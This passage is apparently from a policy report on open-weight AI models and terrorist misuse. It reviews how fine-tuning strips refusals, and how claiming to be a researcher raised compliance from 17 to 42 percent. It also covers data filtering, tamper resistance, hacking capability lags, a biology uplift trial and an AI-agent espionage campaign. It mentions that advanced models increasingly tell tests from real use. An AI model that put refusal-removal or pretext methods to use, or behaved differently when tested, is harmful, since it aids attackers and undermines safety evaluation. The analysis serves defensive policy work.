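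Hadley calls a model's size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because the barrier disappears once someone with the means hosts the model for others. He is right that size does not guarantee safety, but it would still keep many groups from using the largest models until they found such a host.

### Removing refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so further training can remove the refusals without destroying the model's usefulness. Hadley cites research that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about one percent for less than $200. Other researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removing refusals gets harder as models grow, and doing it clumsily can make a model noticeably worse. But modified versions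 appear on the same public sites as the originals, sometimes within days.

Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which piloted its own benchmark on 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were versions from public sites that had been stripped of their refusals. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent. Two models are a small sample, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, but one would expect this result from models altered this way.

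The pilot also suggests that many attackers don't need a stripped copy. When the testers claimed to be researchers instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance with the same requests rose from 17 to 42 percent. These figures probably understate the problem, because the testers asked each question only once, while a real attacker would persist after a refusal.

Some models refuse less reliably than others before anyone tampers with them. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not reject requests to make biological weapons as reliably as American models did. They give no figures and use this one case to support the much broader claim that China's open models are riskier than American ones. There is some further evidence for that claim. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight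 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. CTC Sentinel reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two governments' testing bodies, found that even the hosted version of Kimi K3 attempted to develop software exploits despite its safeguards.

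In Hadley's pilot, however, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind the two safest models, Anthropic's Claude and a model from Abu Dhabi. Differences between developers may matter more than differences between countries.

Better refusals would make much more difference on hosted services than in published weights. If Moonshot improved a hosted model's refusals, someone using a false account would get less help, and Moonshot could keep improving the refusals as it learned of new ways around them. An attacker who downloaded a published model could remove its improved refusals with a little money and effort, or wait for somebody else to do so. Common guidelines on refusals, such as those Chan proposed to the two governments, would therefore do little to prevent misuse of downloaded models.

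### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only what the model has learned, so there is less to recover if it never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one model on the whole collection and the others on versions without documents on dual-use biology, which could serve both medicine and weapons.

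The researchers built a filter with two stages. The first searched every document for words on a long list of technical terms. More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. Filtering used less than one percent as much computing power as training. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the word list had flagged, about 8 percent of the total, because they preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous material through.

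The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Many could be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a stricter version of the test, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

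To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed from their training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still performed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly broke one of those earlier defences, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

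This is the best result so far for an open-weight safeguard, but it's easy to overrate. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at the rental rate assumed above. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They expect attackers to run short of suitable text instead, and point out that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A terrorist group would need to assemble something similar, probably with expert help. A hostile government could do this easily, but the US–China pledge is about non-state actors, whom the cost may deter.

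A filter cannot stop someone from giving a model the missing information when they use it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding a defence called circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. But no defence worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

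How serious this is depends on how much the model adds to the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it adds little, because someone who can find the right document could read it himself. They also made their questions trivial for a layman with the summary at hand, so the test shows that a filtered model can extract answers from a text it is given, but not whether it could guide a beginner through laboratory work. But attackers often struggle to understand what they have found, and a larger model with good general knowledge of biology might well help with that.

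It is also not known whether filtering works at full scale. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, which were weak even for their size. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. It is probably not well suited to removing hacking skill, which overlaps heavily with the ordinary programming that customers pay for. Chinese developers who have published models with reduced cyber ability face this difficulty.

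### Testing a misused copy before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can also test how dangerous it might become by misusing a copy. OpenAI did this in 2025 with the larger of its two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not build such a model but could train it further. They used OpenAI's training software, which is probably better than anything a terrorist group could get.

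They first trained a copy to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up. They then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser, and another at hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They wanted to see whether either would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High", which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

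OpenAI judged that neither copy reached the High level. The biology copy did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3. The hacking copy improved very little. In five simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. The team estimated that the copy would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching publicly available code for flaws, but would have trouble making them unnoticed against a live system.

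OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisory group accepted these findings. It also gives a second reason for publishing: another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. If anything, this comparison overstates the danger gpt-oss adds, since the team did not train the competing models for misuse and so probably underestimated them. But a long series of developers could each truthfully say that their model was only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger kept growing. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider the absolute danger as well as the increase.

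The tests have other limits. The researchers had little specialised training data, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Someone may later find a better way to bring out the model's abilities, and OpenAI would be unable to withdraw the model. The findings also apply to only one model, from August 2025, so they are not evidence that Kimi K3 is safe.

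One of their results seems at odds with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet the model did about as well in biology as one would predict from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn most of the material from half a dataset, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed everything their word list flagged. If so, the public learns very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how the model did when someone tried to train the knowledge back in.

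Such tests remain rare. In July 2026, Hadley wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had tried to remove the model's safeguards and published the results. He seems to have overlooked gpt-oss, but one exception in a year of frequent releases hardly weakens his complaint. DeepSeek has since promised to test models without its hosted safeguards before publishing them.

### Building models that resist tampering

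The remaining option is a model that anyone can download but that is hard to retrain for harm. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build one. Some train the model against simulated attackers, so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability take much longer. Others try to make the model forget a subject it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Tampering Attack Resistance, a leading method of the first kind, as promising but early-stage and technically demanding. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's general abilities.

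Making models forget a forbidden subject has worked no better. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and that very little further training, on unrelated material, has been enough to bring it back. Even where forgetting succeeds, a capable model can relearn the subject from a document in the conversation, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues also found in filtering.

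It is hard to tell which defences are improving because each team chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of nine attacks, and tests them on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A shared test makes it harder for developers to claim success against a weak attack of their own choosing. However, it can only show that a model withstood those nine attacks, and attackers can use others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of such defences among the main gaps in the evidence, although large developers have begun to use some of them.

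Two newer ideas would change what a developer publishes. One is to train a model so that its dangerous abilities sit in a separate part, which the developer does not publish. The other is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware with a key. Requiring a key would restore some of the control that developers normally lose by publishing weights, though many users would no longer call the model open. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated the first idea only in small models, and no one has demonstrated the second on a frontier model.

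Scientists have at least put open-weight risks on the international agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing these risks an "area of mutual interest", because open-weight models cross borders and no single developer can control them. It recommends work on filtering and on tests of misused copies. It also concedes that some models might enable acute misuse even if published with safeguards. The only dependable way to keep such a model from terrorists today is not to publish its weights.

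## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in dangerous abilities

Withholding a model's weights can keep a dangerous ability from others only until someone else releases an open-weight model that has it. Recent open-weight models have matched the best closed models at hacking roughly four to seven months later, but they are further behind at carrying out a long attack across a whole network. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for biological weapons.

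### What the lag measures

The lag is the length of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. For a given level of ability x, it is

lag(x) = t_open(x) − t_closed(x)

where t_closed(x) is the date on which a closed model first reached that level and t_open(x) the date on which an open-weight model did.

Keeping a model closed can keep its abilities from a group only until an open-weight model matches them, unless the group can't run the open-weight model. The group could get those abilities sooner if someone steals the closed model or if it uses the model through an intermediary.

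A difference of a few months in the lag matters a good deal to defenders. Suppose attackers can only wait for publication and defenders need six months on average to finish their repairs, as in the earlier example built on Commey's model. The chance that the defenders finish in time is then 1 − e^(−2τ), where τ is the lag in years. This is 49 percent for a lag of four months and 69 percent for seven.

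Lag is how long ago closed models had the ability that the best open-weight model has now, which is different from the current gap in ability between them. The June comparison *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on a widely used index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will reach 60, which could take much longer if closed models have just made an unusual jump.

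### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This rule is lenient, since an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

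Even an estimate of six months may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that companies have built but not released.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. It put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, including two whose questions no developer could have trained on. This choice of tests probably explains part of the difference from Epoch's four-month estimate. DeepSeek's model was also only one of several leading open-weight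 models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June, was about level with a closed model from the previous December, according to Tabbit's summary of a later CAISI report, so it was about six months behind.

According to NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, a 400-point lead on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model d points ahead has 10^(d/400) times the odds. If the leading model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points behind solves it about one time in eleven. Patient attackers can partly make up for such a gap by trying again.

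### Estimates for hacking

General ability is a rough guide to danger, since a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking directly. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released before them.

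AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight call for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched a closed model from five months earlier.

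The institute then tested the models in simulated company networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps from first entry to final goal, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. None of the networks has a security team looking for intruders, so real companies should be harder to attack.

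AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. According to The Decoder, the Australian group Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months using its own 291 tasks. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks that AI models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open-weight models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as closed models can.

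Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which isn't reflected in comparisons that give each model the same number of attempts. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not much if it always gets stuck at the same step.

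Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on the long attack in July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. It was much further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break in. It did not gain full control of the target on any of 41 flaws in Chrome, while the strongest American models did so on 20.

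### The tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced three weeks after that assessment, has had its hacking ability tested more thoroughly than any other open-weight model. The table compares its results with those of closed models. Mythos 5, a version of June's Claude Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards, is stronger than April's Mythos Preview.

| What the test measures | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
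|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws in code | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Progress towards a working Chrome exploit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Complete Chrome exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Seizing control of a running program | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
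| Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

Z.ai's figures come from its own announcement, and nobody had verified them when Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters in August. The company had an interest in looking good, but it admitted a large gap in turning flaws into attacks, which makes its claim of parity in finding flaws somewhat easier to believe.

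Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview have "now arrived" in public. Their main evidence is the Chrome test, in which GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. That difference, six successes in 410 attempts, is too small to distinguish from chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that both models nearly always failed a second test, Anthropic's own, but that GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

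Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. But the person in both cases worked for a leading AI company, and a beginner might not have known what to ask for or when the model had gone wrong.

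Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, examined longer operations in which a model must coordinate several steps that depend on each other. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, but another closed model had completed 12 of 12 in its own assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in those three scenarios GLM-5.3 entered protected services, set up other routes through the network and ran actions on several machines. It refused none of the attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* points out, in reporting the GPT-6 Astra comparison, that the tests were not identical. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but 3 of 13 and 9 of 10 are far enough apart that different scenarios are unlikely to account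 for all of it.

In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. This fits Anthropic's result, because four months before GLM-5.3's August release is April, the month of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer estimate from October, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the model's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, but counting back from October gives March or April, which nearly agrees with CAISI's estimate. A lag measured on a given day, unlike one measured at release, keeps growing until somebody publishes a better open model.

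### Why one test shows parity and another a wide gap

Anthropic and Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with closed models of different ages. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, while OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only in September, as AFP reported. An open-weight model can match the older closed model and still be far behind the newer one. Z.ai's results fit this explanation, because GLM-5.3 is also well behind the June model, Mythos 5, at building exploits.

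The two tests also require different things. Writing an exploit for Chrome is difficult, but it is a single task on one program, and a model can start over if it fails. An attack on a network is a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. If a model gets only one try at each step and succeeds with probability p, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Over 32 steps, a model with a 99 percent chance of success at each step completes 72 percent of its attacks, while a model with a 95 percent chance completes 19 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, which reduces this difference, but a slight difference in reliability still leads to a large difference in results.

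GLM-5.2 had shown the same pattern a few months earlier. It trailed closed models by four months on AISI's short tasks and by nearly seven on the simulated networks. It also did best on the most narrowly defined tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. AISI adds that its runs don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

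Memory may have helped GLM-5.3 on the easier kind of test. When Irregular asked it to find flaws in public code, about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined relied partly on code the model had reconstructed from memory. In another test, the model repeatedly reconstructed code this way even though Irregular had told it not to. The Chrome test uses flaws that are already public, so a model may have seen some of the fixes in training, but it can't have memorized a network built for the test. Closed models may benefit from memory too, and GLM-5.3 can't have remembered the previously unknown browser flaws it found with Anthropic's researchers.

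Performance on long attacks is probably the better measure when the goal is to deny capabilities to terrorists. A model that writes exploits helps a lot if the attacker already knows how to break into a network, but an attacker without that skill needs a model that can manage the whole operation. Open-weight models were still unreliable at that in autumn 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

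*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on 7 April mainly because it could turn flaws into usable attack components and combine these into complete attacks. Earlier models could already find many flaws. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights later that month, after a short delay for safety tests. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gained four to five months.

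Within five months, an open-weight model very nearly reproduced Mythos Preview's April jump in ability on Anthropic's exploit tests. This was faster than the earlier trend suggested. Epoch AI had combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, which suggested that even closed models would not catch up until about November. In July, AISI had warned that the lag it measured could not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump.

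During those months, the organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those discoveries stop attackers from using the flaws only if somebody repairs the software and users install the repairs. Fasano and colleagues count discoveries, which come earlier and more easily than repairs. A hospital with old equipment may wait months for the manufacturer's update, or never get one.

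A security fix can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before most users receive the update that contains it. In a report of 29 October listed by Epoch, researchers had GLM-5.3 study these fixes and find ways to attack browsers that did not have them yet. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim needed to click only once. Before such models existed, few attackers could do this in the days between a fix and an update. Software companies now have to shorten that interval, which a head start on finding flaws doesn't do.

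Publishing GLM-5.3 also gave its abilities to defenders whom Anthropic had not selected, including all those in China. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, some in the Linux kernel. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders but think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

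Defenders had feared that closed models would have no lead over open-weight ones. By the end of August, this was true only of finding flaws, which an open model could do about as well as the best closed ones, if Z.ai's figures are right. It could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview but was well short of Mythos 5, and it was also well short of the best closed models at running long attacks. Terrorists who planned to use a model as a tool for skilled hackers therefore had most of what Anthropic had withheld in April, but those who needed it to replace skilled hackers did not.

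### Biology

No institution appears to have published an estimate of the lag for weapons biology. AISI states that its figures cover only hacking and can't be used to infer the lag in other abilities. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers biology in terms of safeguards, meaning whether the model refuses, and doesn't estimate how far the model's knowledge trails that of closed models. The natural-science questions in general indexes are a poor substitute because they test ordinary chemistry and physics as well as biology and provide little information about laboratory work.

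OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss allow a rough guess at the lag. The copy that the company trained for biology came close to o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss. This suggests a lag of around four months or somewhat more in August 2025. That guess rests on one pair of models, more than a year old, and the lag could well be different today. Developers of closed models have become more careful about what their models reveal in this field, so outsiders know less about the level that open models would have to match.

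### Whether the lag will shrink or grow

American officials think Chinese developers keep up partly by copying. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models by training their own models on the answers. The agencies said this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six. China called the accusation "groundless".

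Z.ai has faced a similar suspicion from the software company Graphistry, which suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which also reported Graphistry's suggestion. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of copying, because developers train on much of the same public text, and the internet now includes a great deal of AI-written text.

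If copying is important, American companies can lengthen the lag by watching their customers more closely or by releasing less. No Chinese organisation had official access to Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 came close to its results. However, a developer that wanted to copy the new abilities could have used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling on 23 April and which AISI found had made a similar jump in hacking. The case therefore shows that withholding one model is not enough, but it does not show how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from Z.ai's own research.

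A model trained on another model's answers does not necessarily stay behind it. A security researcher writing at Dualuse tested GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had allegedly trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on a set of real security flaws that the researcher's team had found earlier, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank.

The lag would grow if closed models made another jump like April's, or if Chinese developers ran short of computing power under American chip controls. It would shrink if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, which suggests he would not want to slow down alone.

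Developers of open-weight models can also lengthen the lag by keeping their best models closed, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-Max, and a single company's choice can matter a great deal. On the Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 seized control of a program 4 percent of the time, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers, none of the open-weight models in that comparison would have had the ability at the end of September.

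## How much downloadable models help terrorists and criminals

The third premise of the argument against the pledge is that published models make a real difference to what terrorists can do. Test scores can't establish this, because a model may score well and still be of little use to someone planning an attack. Real intrusions in 2026 show that AI helps hackers, probably including some with little skill, though hosted models often served them as well as downloadable ones. The best evidence on biological weapons is a single trial with models from 2025. The case about terrorists is largely inferred from what criminals, spies and laboratory volunteers have managed to do.

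### Help compared with what?

Marginal uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker beyond what he could get without it. If his chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the uplift is

p₁ − p₀

Researchers often report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which can mislead when p₀ is tiny. A model that raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 has tripled it, yet 9,997 attempts in 10,000 still fail. Nobody would worry much about that increase for burglary, but they might for an attempt to start an epidemic.

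The answer also depends on what an attacker would use without the model. An attacker with no AI still has search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools. One who can't download a model may still open an account with a hosted service, perhaps under a false name. And one who can't get the newest open-weight model can use an older one. The same model can therefore look very helpful compared with no AI and almost useless compared with an older open model. Since nobody can recall published weights, Washington and Beijing would need to compare new models with older open ones to see what they would gain by limiting future releases.

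This approach draws heavily on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Their six steps are listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk without open models and the existing defences. The analyst next presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states any assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, and judged the research insufficient to show how much risk open models added beyond existing technology. They also found that some disagreements arose because researchers had covered different steps and made different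 assumptions.

That judgement concerned the models and studies of early 2024. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with a baseline. They accept the idea of marginal risk but argue that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model will do later. Other people can fine-tune the model, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model's refusals are easy to get around. Testing before release has also become harder, because advanced models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. They propose specifying in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation, though its results could inform only the developer's next release.

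### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

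The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

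The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after basic pipetting, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, the team pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling of it.

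Errors in the models' advice partly explain why they didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies, mistakes that beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos make it easier than text does to learn how to handle cells without contaminating them. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used them less.

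The trial doesn't rule out a real effect, even for the AI models of 2025. So few people in either group finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated how many beginners would finish, and the result doesn't support their expectation that AI would more than double that share.

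The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Newer models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that already does. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with this year's general models. The researchers also tested no open-weight model, but their results still give some idea of what such models offered in 2025. Participants used the companies' models with the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, switched off. In that respect they were closer to someone with a downloaded model than to an ordinary customer. The models included o3, and OpenAI's biology-trained copy of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in written tests. So gpt-oss, the best American open-weight model of August 2025, would probably have helped these beginners about as much as the closed models did.

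A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, so the participants did not have to obtain them without arousing suspicion, and they did the tasks as separate exercises, some of them simplified. But five people with almost no experience completed the central tasks in eight weeks with only the internet for help, although lack of skill stopped most of the beginners.

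### Spies with a DeepSeek model

Evidence about hacking comes from real attacks, and the best-known case of the autumn involved a Chinese model. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published by the American security company CrowdStrike on 29 October, describes attacks that used DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the company's findings at greater length. The attackers targeted "more than 200 distinct organizations worldwide", in at least 14 countries, over 11 days.

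CrowdStrike calls the group responsible Vapor Panda. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, describes it as backed by the Chinese state. Its targets included foreign ministries, a European prime minister's office, and American defence and semiconductor companies, which suggests spying rather than theft or terrorism. This is easy to miss in later summaries. The reporters Ding and Anderson, for instance, mention the 14 countries in one sentence and attribute the attacks only to "hackers".

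The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. A human operator chose the target and the goal, and a main AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) divided the work among other agents. These agents kept a shared record of what they had learned and tried another route when one failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, and the operator gave instructions when a decision was needed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that a hacker at a keyboard typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

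The model seems to have added speed more than skill. CrowdStrike found familiar techniques, and in at least one attack, on a Greek government body, the agents depended on a 2022 file that the operator gave them. The file contained keys to the organisation's mail server, and the agents used them to read officials' mail. The organisation had probably never changed the keys. An experienced hacker could have done the same with that file, but not on so many networks at once.

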